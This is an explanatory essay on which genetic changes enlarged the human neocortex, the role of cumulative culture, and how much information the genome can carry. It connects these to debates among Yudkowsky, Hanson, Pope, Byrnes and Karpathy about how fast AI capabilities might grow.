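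In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset*, Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) avoided the second problem. They put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex, together with the human DNA that normally controls when and how strongly it is active. Its activity matched that in human fetuses. At 101 days of pregnancy, the modified fetuses had a larger cortex, folds that normal marmosets lack at that age, and more basal radial glia and upper-layer neurons. This is much better evidence for a role in human evolution than the ferret result. Heide and Huttner explain that the team stopped at the fetal stage because a larger cortex might have caused seizures or other suffering. As a result, nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

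The closest evidence to a behavioural test comes from mice. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites work by Xing and colleagues on mice bred to express the gene at natural levels. These mice had a larger cortex into adulthood and better cognitive abilities than ordinary mice. More cortical neurons can apparently improve a mouse's cognition, but this result doesn't show whether they would give an ape language.

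The gene's age also makes it less likely that ARHGAP11B enlarged the brain on its own. Fossils show little growth in brain size until about 2 million years ago, some 3 million years after the gene appeared. The C-to-G mutation may have come much later than the gene duplication, or the gene may have needed other changes, or more food, before it made much difference. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator in human neocortex development* reports that ARHGAP11B increases the number of basal radial glia more strongly alongside GLUD2, a metabolic gene that arose earlier in apes. This supports the idea that ARHGAP11B works with other genes.

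### NOTCH2NL and TKTL1

The NOTCH2NL genes are partial copies of the gene NOTCH2. They strengthen Notch signalling, a form of communication between cells that keeps progenitors from turning into neurons. Researchers have studied them in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells in a dish. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that extra NOTCH2NL in human organoids or mouse embryos prolonged the stage in which progenitors renew themselves. Removing the genes made progenitors turn into neurons sooner and produce fewer of them.

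People missing the part of chromosome 1 that contains NOTCH2NL tend to have small heads, and those with an extra copy tend to have large ones. This region contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL may not be the only cause. The duplication is also associated with autism, which suggests that a larger brain isn't necessarily more capable.

*Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* compares 70 human and 12 ape genomes, counting each person's two sets of chromosomes separately. It dates the working human copies to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago, which fits the start of brain growth much better than the date for ARHGAP11B does. One copy, NOTCH2NLA, appeared in every human genome. People vary in how many of the other copies they have, so those probably aren't all essential for a human-sized cortex.

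The claim about TKTL1 concerns a later period. Nearly all living people have a version of this gene that differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version increased the number of basal radial glia in mouse and ferret embryos, while the Neanderthal version did not. Organoids edited to carry the Neanderthal version had fewer of these cells. Pinson's team proposed that modern humans therefore produced more neurons in the frontal cortex than Neanderthals did.

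If so, living people with the Neanderthal version should have noticeably different frontal lobes. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* identified 46 women and 16 men with this version in UK Biobank, a large health database. The variant had little effect on the shape of their frontal lobes or on their overall cognition.

This is strong evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, and 45 of the women also carried a modern copy, so only 17 people had no modern version. Their other genes were modern and might compensate in ways that a Neanderthal's would not. Even so, the result shows that it is unsafe to infer a difference between adult brains from a difference in progenitor counts. Nobody has been able to run the same check on ARHGAP11B.

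### Human accelerated regions

Many of the relevant changes may lie outside genes. A human accelerated region is a stretch of DNA that stayed almost the same during the evolution of other animals but changed quickly in humans. Its long stability suggests that it does something useful. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development and cognitive flexibility* reports about 3,000 known regions, with an average length of 260 letters. About 96% of them do not code for proteins, and perhaps half are enhancers, which help control how active a gene is.

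*Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions during human and chimpanzee neurodevelopment* finds that these regions mainly change the activity of genes that their chimpanzee counterparts also control. This fits the idea that evolution adjusted an existing programme for building brains and added little to it.

HARE5 is the best-tested example. This enhancer controls FZD8, a gene for a receptor that affects whether progenitors divide. In 2015 Boyd and colleagues gave mice an extra FZD8 gene, controlled by either the human or the chimpanzee version of HARE5. With the human version, progenitors divided faster and the cortex grew larger. A commentary, *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, objected that the two groups of mice might have received different numbers of copies, inserted at different places in the genome. It called for experiments that instead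 replace the mouse's own enhancer.

Liu, Mosti and colleagues (2025), in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis*, found that mice with a human enhancer had a larger cortex with more excitatory neurons. The mice's radial glia first renewed themselves more often and later produced more neurons. In human and chimpanzee cells, the team traced the human enhancer's stronger activity to four single-letter changes in its DNA.

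The enlargement was slight. In the paper's published peer reviews, which give estimates based on the first draft, one referee put it at about 6% and another at only 2 to 3%. Deleting the enhancer had a larger effect, shrinking the brain by 5 to 10%. Debra Silver, who led the study, called the changes "subtle" in comments reported by SciTechDaily.

Activity in different regions of the cortex was also more independent in these mice, though it is unclear whether this is an advantage. The total number of synapses did not change, and Liu and colleagues told the referees that each neuron might therefore have fewer connections.

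### The total difference between the genomes

The changes described so far are a tiny fraction of the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. Where the two genomes line up, about 1.37% of single letters differ, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of pseudoautosomal region 1 in humans and great apes*. That is roughly 40 million differences in a genome of 3 billion letters, and about half of them arose on the human line.

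*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presents the first nearly gapless genomes of chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and a gibbon. Depending on the species compared, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another. These unmatched regions affected 5 to 15 times as many DNA letters as single-letter changes did.

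Much of the unmatched DNA is repetitive material near the middles and ends of chromosomes, where even the two sets of chromosomes in one person can match poorly, and some of the gaps reflect the limits of alignment software. The figure of over 12% is therefore not a measure of how much humans differ from chimpanzees in ways that matter for the brain. But some unmatched DNA can still matter, since ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL both arose from duplicated segments, which older comparisons often left out because they were too repetitive to assemble.

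Several counts narrow the search:

- Yoo and colleagues found 3,268 regions that changed especially fast on the human line, including ones with no earlier history of stability. Some may simply mutate easily.
- The same study identified six genes, out of 19,244, that are largely restricted to humans.
- Florio, Heide and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes*, used different criteria and found 15 human-specific genes that are more active in cortical progenitors than in other cells.
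- The 3,000 accelerated regions add up to about 780,000 letters, or 0.026% of the genome.

Modern humans differ far less from Neanderthals. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* reports just under 100 amino acids and around 30,000 letters of non-coding DNA that are the same in nearly all living people but different in Neanderthals. Neanderthals probably shared the earlier changes to progenitors, as their brain size suggests.

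None of these counts is an estimate of how many genetic changes shaped the human brain. Most of the roughly 20 million changes on the human lineage probably do nothing, but searches for accelerated regions detect only clusters of changes, so they can miss an important single-letter change like the one in ARHGAP11B.

### Few changes or many

The experiments make it plausible that a modest number of mutations enlarged the cortex. If each change enlarged it by 2 to 6%, as human HARE5 did in mice, and the effects multiplied, reaching 2.5 times the original size would take between 16 and 46 changes (1.06<sup>16</sup> and 1.02<sup>46</sup> are both about 2.5). A few changes as strong as ARHGAP11B appears to be in marmosets would lower the number. This is only an illustration, because effects in mice may not carry over to apes and genes can strengthen or cancel one another's effects, but it suggests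 that enlargement needed dozens of changes at most, out of millions.

That number covers only the size of the cortex, and researchers have mostly looked for genes that affect size. Florio and colleagues, for example, searched among genes that are active in progenitors. A mutation that alters how neurons connect would not show up in a count of dividing cells. Yoo and colleagues describe a possible example in ADCYAP1, a gene that contains one of their fast-changing regions. It is less active in neurons of the human motor cortex involved in speech than in the same type of neuron in macaques, a difference that could matter for language without adding neurons. Songbirds show a similar reduction in the neurons they use for learned song.

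Changes with small effects are also hard to detect. Referees could disagree about whether HARE5 enlarged the cortex by 2% or 6%, so an effect of 0.2% would be almost undetectable in a study of that size. Hundreds of such changes could still have an important combined effect. *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia and Related Disorders* (2023) lists only 29 regions whose function researchers had tested individually, or about 1% of the total. Researchers have since tested more, including one that *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis* (Mosti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links to cortical expansion, but at this rate most will remain untested for a long time.

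The genetic evidence therefore supports the narrow claim that evolution could add billions of neurons without a new design for each of them, much as an engineer can enlarge a neural network by changing a few settings. Nobody has shown that human-like thinking follows from the enlargement. Raising an ape with a human-sized cortex would be an obvious test, but almost everyone would consider it unethical. If the ape never learned to reason or speak as people do, the cause might be missing changes in wiring, or the lack of a human culture's language and knowledge.

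## Brain growth and culture as causes of human ability

The difference between human and chimpanzee brains is modest compared with the gap between the two species' achievements, which range from wild chimpanzees fishing for termites with twigs to people sequencing the chimpanzee genome. Some writers conclude that a small change to a brain can produce an enormous gain in ability, and that the same could happen with AI. Others think the change mainly let people learn from one another, and that most of the gain came from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations.

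### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Toddlers have human brains but have absorbed little human knowledge, so they are useful for comparing these explanations. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 physical and social tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward while cups moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution and following a person's gaze.

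| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but scored twice as high on the social ones. If people simply had better brains in general, the children should have beaten the apes on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire most other human abilities.

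Two small tests strongly affect this result. The social learning score comes from three trials, and without it the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on physical tasks depends on a single trial with the stick, which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children passed. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill may therefore be a broader ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

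Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the apes and children differed in much more than species. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old, took the tests in cages and had far less experience of human pointing and gestures. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes raised by people did about as well as the children. Two apes is a very small sample, but Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, also report that apes raised by people are generally better at learning from others. Henrich and Tennie set these apes aside because wild apes are never raised by people. But apes raised by people are the better comparison for finding out what an ape's brain can do.

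The tests may also miss differences between brains. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on most groups of tasks, and the macaques beat the chimpanzees at judging what a person was looking at or trying to do. Ravens also do about as well as apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Tests that barely distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, whose brain is several times larger, can't show that a larger brain makes no difference to physical reasoning.

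### What chimpanzees learn from one another

Chimpanzees learn from one another. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a sanctuary in Zambia. Researchers set up a box that released food if a chimpanzee pulled out a drawer, held it open, put in a wooden ball and pushed the drawer back. None of the 66 residents worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after watching. One of them, Rachel, had seen it only nine times, while another chimpanzee, Renate, saw it 406 times without learning it.

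Humans differ from other apes partly in how reliably they copy others. Henrich and Tennie describe an experiment in which two-year-olds copied demonstrations on their first attempt, while apes' copying was weak and showed up only when researchers pooled all their trials. Some primatologists think that wild chimpanzees' techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey also built up over generations, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that researchers have inferred this history without directly documenting it.

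### Cumulative culture

In cumulative culture, each generation keeps most of what earlier ones learned and adds to it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that this process, rather than innate intelligence, explains human dominance. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, recounts one of his examples. The British explorer John Franklin and 128 of his men died in the 1840s after ice trapped their ships off King William Island, in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors had brains as good as those of the Inuit, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothing.

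A simple model shows how a slight improvement in copying could have a very large effect. Suppose each generation passes on a fraction *f* of its skills and invents *a* new ones. The number of skills settles where losses equal additions:

number of skills = *a* ÷ (1 − *f*)

If each generation invents one new skill, a population that passes on 90% of its skills eventually has 10 skills, and one that passes on 99% has 100. A 10% improvement in copying multiplies the eventual total by ten. But the first generation to copy better would have only 10.9 skills instead of 10, and the population would take about 69 generations, or 1,700 years, to gain half of the increase.

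In more detailed simulations for *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues let brain size and learning evolve together. When the animals already learned from one another at the start, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than about 85% accurate. When most animals started out learning alone, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. The team says its assumptions may exaggerate the effect, but such a threshold would help explain why only one lineage had runaway growth in brain size and culture.

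Culture can also change bodies and brains. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), Henrich attributes our small stomachs and short colons to cooking, which does part of the digestion. Learning from others may likewise have favoured better brains. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species, even though both lived in zoos. The comparison involves only two species, which may differ for other reasons. But if brains and culture improved each other, human ability cannot be divided into fixed shares for each.

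### The long delay before farming and science

Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people with brains of nearly modern size lived about 300,000 years ago. Farming began around 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. So 96% of the time since Jebel Irhoud had passed before anyone farmed, and only the last 16 or so of roughly 12,000 generations have had modern science. People made engraved pigments, shell beads and better tools long before farming, but these appear only at some sites and sometimes disappear again.

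A large brain was evidently not enough to produce technology quickly. Cumulative culture could explain the delay, since small, scattered groups invent less and lose skills when a few experts die. Henrich (2016) stresses that larger and better connected populations develop more complex tools. However, the simplest cultural account, a single improvement in copying 300,000 years ago, can't explain why farming came so late, because 98% of the increase in the model above arrives within 10,000 years. Something else must have changed, such as population, climate or the brain itself.

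Some evidence suggests that the brain did change. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared endocasts of early and recent *Homo sapiens*. The oldest had modern volumes but were long and low. The rounder shape of living people's brains emerged gradually and reached its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. On this view, the brain grew first, and its organisation then improved over more than 200,000 years. But a rounder endocast does not show that the circuits inside worked better.

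The origins of farming fit this view poorly. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently, within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Their ancestors had separated long before, so a new mutation can hardly have reached them all at the right moment, whereas a warmer, more stable climate could have. Genetic estimates put the earliest split among living human populations between 100,000 and 300,000 years ago, and children from every population can learn to read and do algebra. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors' brains already had most of what these skills require, though later interbreeding could have spread some improvements.

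### Three readings for AI

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, and returned to them in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky argues that evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a species that could reach the Moon while the brain grew only a few times larger. He sees no sign that each further gain was harder to find than the last. If modest changes could do that, modest improvements to an AI's design might also bring very large gains, and the AI could then improve itself further.

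Hanson credits the gains in human ability mostly to culture. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years or so among farmers and every 15 years or so after industrialisation. The accelerations that came with farming and industry happened without the brain getting any larger. He therefore expects AI to improve through many contributions from many developers, with no single insight putting one system far ahead.

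Yudkowsky's side can answer that culture depends on brains. Chimpanzees have lived near people for a long time without learning to farm, so a biological difference, apparently a small one, must have allowed us to accumulate knowledge. Hanson can accept this and still reject the forecast. In the model above, the benefits of better copying took thousands of years to appear because the knowledge did not exist yet. But this reply is weaker for AI, since the knowledge now exists in writing and a machine able to absorb it wouldn't have to wait for it to accumulate.

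Pope thinks human ability leapt ahead because culture let people pass on some of what they learned, and that this reason doesn't apply to AI. Nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die. A brain makes a billion or more updates in a generation. Even if only one in ten thousand is passed on, that is at least 100,000 updates for every generation of genetic change, so he concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution.

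AI developers have never wasted learning on that scale. They put most of their computation into long training runs and keep the trained network, rather than deleting the result of billions of learning steps and keeping only a small adjustment to the design. Language models also have access to culture from the start, because they learn from human text. Developers often train a new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Recovering that computation could not cause anything like the human leap.

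Pope's figure of 100,000 is much less secure than the argument around it, because it treats one update in a brain as worth as much as one generation of natural selection and ignores skills that people learn and later lose. Slow progress over most of the last 300,000 years suggests that these losses were heavy. His claim that AI never had the bottleneck also needs qualifying. A model that works out something new while helping a user usually keeps none of it in its weights unless developers include the result in later training. If models could pool what they learned in use, they might improve much faster, though nobody knows whether the learning wasted now is anywhere near as much as the waste that culture removed.

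Pope thinks rapid progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans. He objects to using human evolution as evidence for such a jump. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2018. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so it could leave large gains untouched until selection happened to favour them. AI developers already select for useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook easy gains.

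### What would separate the explanations

Researchers have several times raised apes among people, which tests whether culture is enough to produce human ability. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to use hundreds of symbols and understood spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child, but no ape has learned what a schoolchild learns. Raising people without an inherited culture would be unethical, but deaf children in Nicaragua came close to having no inherited language. When new schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s, they developed their own sign language, which younger pupils made more complex. A biological difference between humans and apes is clearly necessary, and it includes more than accurate copying, because these children had no complete language to copy.

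The remaining disagreement is about how much that difference would achieve without accumulated knowledge, and whether the brain kept improving after it reached modern size. If it did, genes that affect how neurons connect should show signs of strong selection within the last 300,000 years, and toolkits should become richer as those variants spread. If culture was the main cause, toolkits should become richer as populations grow larger and better connected, whatever their genes. The two explanations will be hard to separate because copying improved through both genetic and cultural change. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* suggests that early improvements, such as a better understanding of other minds, were at least partly genetic, and that later ones, such as formal teaching, were cultural.

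AI developers can test the two influences separately by training different designs on the same text, or the same design on different text, with equal computation. If a small change in design produced a large, general gain from the same text, that would support Yudkowsky's expectation for AI even if Hanson is right about human history.

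## How much of a brain's ability the genome can carry

Everything a brain inherits genetically has to fit into DNA, which has a known capacity. That includes the inherited difference between human and ape brains. Some AI researchers conclude that evolution gave us a way of learning and very little ready-made knowledge, which would leave engineers much less to reproduce.

The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each pair is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Recording just one bit for each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome.

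*Lost in translation* makes a similar calculation and points out that the comparison favours the genome, because it assumes that every letter of DNA helps to build the brain and that a synapse holds only one bit. A full wiring diagram would also have to record which neuron each synapse comes from. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so doing this for every synapse would take 450 TB.

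Other figures for the size of the genome differ mainly in how people convert letters into bytes. An essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives 400 MB for 3 billion base pairs, which is about one bit per letter, or half the usual figure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives three gigabytes in *Andrej Karpathy*, his interview with the AI researcher. That is right if each letter takes up a full byte. On any of these figures, the genome is thousands of times too small to list the brain's connections.

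The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the brain's connections, such as which types of cell send fibres to which layer. Similarly, a one-page knitting pattern can specify a jumper with tens of thousands of stitches. Such rules also explain how genomes of similar size can produce a mouse brain with about 70 million neurons and a human brain with 86 billion.

Epoch AI goes further and argues that the genome is too small to hold even a highly condensed form of the brain's "weights." (In an artificial network, weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection.) On this view, evolution is like designing a network and its training procedure, and only lifetime learning is like training it.

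The sizes alone don't justify such a strong conclusion. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, has about 60 million weights, or 60 MB at one byte each. In 2015 engineers compressed it to about 7 MB without losing accuracy. The human genome could therefore hold many copies of a network already trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object. Cells have no known way of copying such a file into synapses, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. But the capacity argument rules out only a separate instruction for each connection, so a good deal of skill could still be inherited.

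### How much of the genome selection has shaped

Much of the 775 MB may not affect how well the body works. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that at least 7% of the human genome is under purifying selection, meaning small changes there tend to reduce survival or reproduction. Seven per cent of their rounded total of 700 MB is 49 MB, about as much as the text of 80 books.

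They call this estimate naive and use a standard model of evolution to explain why. In the model, a population starts with a random genome and accumulates helpful mutations until no single change would help. If each letter affects survival independently, about three-quarters of the letters have to change, because a random letter is wrong three times out of four. The final genome contains a lot of information about what works.

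If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, a genome of 5 million letters stops evolving after about 17 helpful mutations. Any further change would do harm, so every letter is under purifying selection. Counting those letters at two bits each gives 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is still as random as it was at the start.

Real genomes lie between these extremes, so 49 MB could be much too high. Counting selected letters can also miss information because, as Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, a single bit can be spread over many places in the genome, each under very weak selection. They measure information by comparing the genomes that evolution would probably produce with and without selection. Nobody has measured the whole human genome this way, but Hledík and colleagues think the answer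 is probably far below the maximum of about 6 billion bits.

### How fast selection adds information

The amount of information the human line gained after it separated from the chimpanzee line is more relevant to the argument about AI. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a helpful gene variant. In each generation, half the population dies without offspring, but no carriers do. If the population stays the same size, the carriers' share doubles every generation, and after ten generations everyone has the variant. Picking one possibility out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection has added one bit per generation.

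The geneticist Motoo Kimura used related reasoning in 1961 to estimate that higher organisms had gained around 100 million bits (12.5 MB) of genetic information since the Cambrian period began more than 500 million years ago. The physicist David MacKay later compared species that reproduce with and without sex. He found that species reproducing without sex can gain at most about one bit per generation if half of the offspring survive.

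If the human and chimpanzee lines separated 6.5 million years ago, about 260,000 generations of 25 years have passed since then. At one bit per generation, the human line would have gained 260,000 bits, or about 33 kilobytes (kB), the size of a 5,500-word essay in plain text. This estimate alone does not show that whatever distinguishes our brains from a chimpanzee's must be a very short program.

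But this limit doesn't apply to us. As *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts, MacKay showed that a species gains information from selection faster when parents' genes recombine. Without sex, a helpful mutation can spread only along with the rest of the genome in which it arose. Recombination brings together helpful variants from different parents, so selection can act on many at once. The number of helpful variants in a child then varies much like the number of heads in *G* coin tosses, where *G* is large and the typical variation is proportional to √*G*. Keeping the better half of the children improves about that many places in the genome in one generation.

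MacKay's limit with sex is therefore about √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. If we count only the 49 MB under purifying selection, *G* is about 390 million and its square root is about 20,000. Over 260,000 generations this allows 650 MB, which is 20,000 times the 33 kB. It is also 13 times what the 49 MB could hold, so the limit is too high to be useful.

This generous limit assumes that each place in the genome has an independent effect and that survival depends entirely on genes. Hledík and colleagues proved a more general one:

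information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are. If half of the population has no chance and the other half has equal chances, *C* is one bit. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to 20,000 bits per generation. Some of those bits might be about how common different variants are in the population, so a typical individual's genome could gain less.

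Real selection on the brain was probably far weaker. Roseman and Auerbach estimated that a 10% larger brain led to roughly 0.1% more offspring. Brain size varies by about 10% within our species, so these differences would have made the number of offspring vary by about 0.1%. Squaring this gives a variance of one millionth, and *C* can be at most about 1.4 times the variance. For a population of 10,000, the formula allows about 0.03 bits per generation, or 3,500 bits over the 120,000 generations in which brains tripled in size.

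That is less than half a kilobyte, enough to specify about 1,700 letters of DNA. The figure is rough and covers only selection on size, not on other traits such as how neurons connect. But it is consistent with the genetic evidence that a few dozen mutations could have enlarged the cortex. Hledík and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of inequality, selection adds the most information to the genome when it acts weakly on many places. Much of what selection added to the human brain could therefore be changes too small for current experiments to detect.

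Even if the human addition was only 33 kB, it might still be hard to find. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, takes only a few hundred lines of code, but nobody published it until 2017, after decades of research on neural networks.

### Networks grown from a small genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the requirement that the rules for wiring a brain fit into a genome that holds much less information than the wiring. He and his colleagues tested how much ability such a genome can encode (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). Their "genome" was a small neural network that took labels for two neurons in a larger network and calculated how strong the connection between them should be.

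On image-recognition tasks, the genome could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the wiring it described. Some of the networks it produced still performed almost as well before any training of their own as fully trained ones. This supports the point about AlexNet by showing that a compact set of rules can build a network that already does something useful.

However, the small network learned its rules from large networks that had already been trained. The experiment shows that good compressed wiring exists for these tasks, but evolution would have to find it another way, because animals don't write what they have learned back into their genes.

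A 2026 simulation followed biology more closely in this respect. Each network inherited a slightly altered copy of its parent's starting weights and then practised a task. The networks that did best after practice were the most likely to become parents, but they passed on only their starting weights. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned the task well, whether or not they could do it from the start.

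The first task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary training and selection without learning each produced networks that balanced the pole for all 1,000. After 2,000 generations, the combined method's network kept the pole up for only about five steps, compared with seven for an untrained network. Yet its pushes to the left or right matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

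The benefit was clearer on a second task, in which networks learned facts about categories, such as that a canary can fly. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 rounds of training to pass 99% accuracy, while a network produced by 4,000 generations of selection needed 148.

Producing this head start took 40 million rounds of practice, with 100 networks in each of 4,000 generations practicing for 100 rounds each. It saves each later learner about 1,450 rounds, so the rounds saved would match the rounds used only after about 28,000 learners. That can be worthwhile in evolution because every animal has to learn for itself, whereas an AI developer can train one network and copy it.

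The simulation is also weak evidence about learning in general. Every generation faced the same task, so selection may have just moved the starting weights closer to the solution. The simulation had no genomic bottleneck either, since offspring inherited a value for every weight.

### Whether the cortex starts out useful

In 2019 Zador argued that animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them act at once or learn very quickly, and that most of their behaviour doesn't come from clever learning. Shuvaev and colleagues mention spiders that build webs and whales that swim soon after birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds turtles that head for the sea as soon as they hatch.

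The monkey's fear of snakes, another of Shuvaev and colleagues' examples, is less clear. In the 1980s Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that monkeys raised in a laboratory showed little fear of snakes until they saw other monkeys react with fear. When the researchers edited videos to make other monkeys seem afraid of flowers, the monkeys watching did not learn to fear flowers. They had apparently inherited a readiness to learn to fear snakes but not flowers.

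Byrnes, who thinks the neocortex runs a roughly uniform learning procedure, agrees that much behaviour is innate but thinks Zador treats the brain too much as a single unit. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume contributes nothing useful until it has learned something, like a network that starts with random weights. This includes the whole cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, the main part of the basal ganglia. Innate behaviour would have to come from the rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain that regulates drives such as hunger.

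Genes still provide the cortex's learning rules and set how fast its different areas learn, so it is not a blank slate. Byrnes gives an invented example of how the innate parts of the brain could guide it. A bird might hatch with a brainstem that can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one, and the rest of its brain could then learn to sing by trial and error.

As part of his evidence, Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and begins to do so only gradually, over the first year and beyond. Experiments on cats also support him. Kittens whose cortex was removed soon after birth grew up able to walk, eat and groom themselves.

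His other main argument is about the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify each cell's inputs, and thinks those inputs are random at a small scale. In fruit flies, cells that seem to do a similar job are connected differently in genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is random, the genome can't specify in advance what each mixed signal means, so the cells that receive these signals have to learn it.

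This is a good argument about the cerebellum, but it applies less well to the cortex, where only some areas have such cells. There is also evidence that the cortex is partly organised before any experience of the outside world. In newborn monkeys, for example, some cells in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles. Byrnes can reply that the cortex may begin learning before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes first receive patterned light, and these could serve as practice data. But if any early ability can count as learned in this way, his hypothesis becomes very hard to test. And if the cortex does learn from these waves, evolution may supply some of the practice data as well as the ability to learn.

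Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts about the brain he has managed to explain using this assumption. That isn't strong evidence for anyone else, and he acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists would reject the assumption.

If Byrnes is right, researchers have less to work out, because a learning procedure is usually much simpler than what it learns. He argues that the brain's learning procedure must rely on very general regularities, because people invented quantum mechanics, which had no counterpart in their ancestors' lives. He thinks researchers might understand the procedure well enough to build AGI in five years or in a hundred. If Zador's emphasis is right for the cortex too, a good learning procedure that starts from random weights would lack useful structure that evolution took a long time to find, and developers would need to get that structure from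 somewhere else.

### Text as a replacement for evolution

Human writing is one possible source of a network's starting abilities. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a poor but practical substitute. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has already prepared its brain. AI developers don't know how to repeat that process, so they train a network to imitate documents from the internet, and Karpathy thinks the results are more like ghosts than animals.

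Patel objected that the genome is too small to carry knowledge, so evolution provides a procedure for acquiring it, whereas pretraining fills a model with facts. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because a model learning to predict text also develops general methods, such as picking up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt. He thinks the facts may even hinder models, which rely on them too much, and he would like to find a way to remove many of them while keeping the methods.

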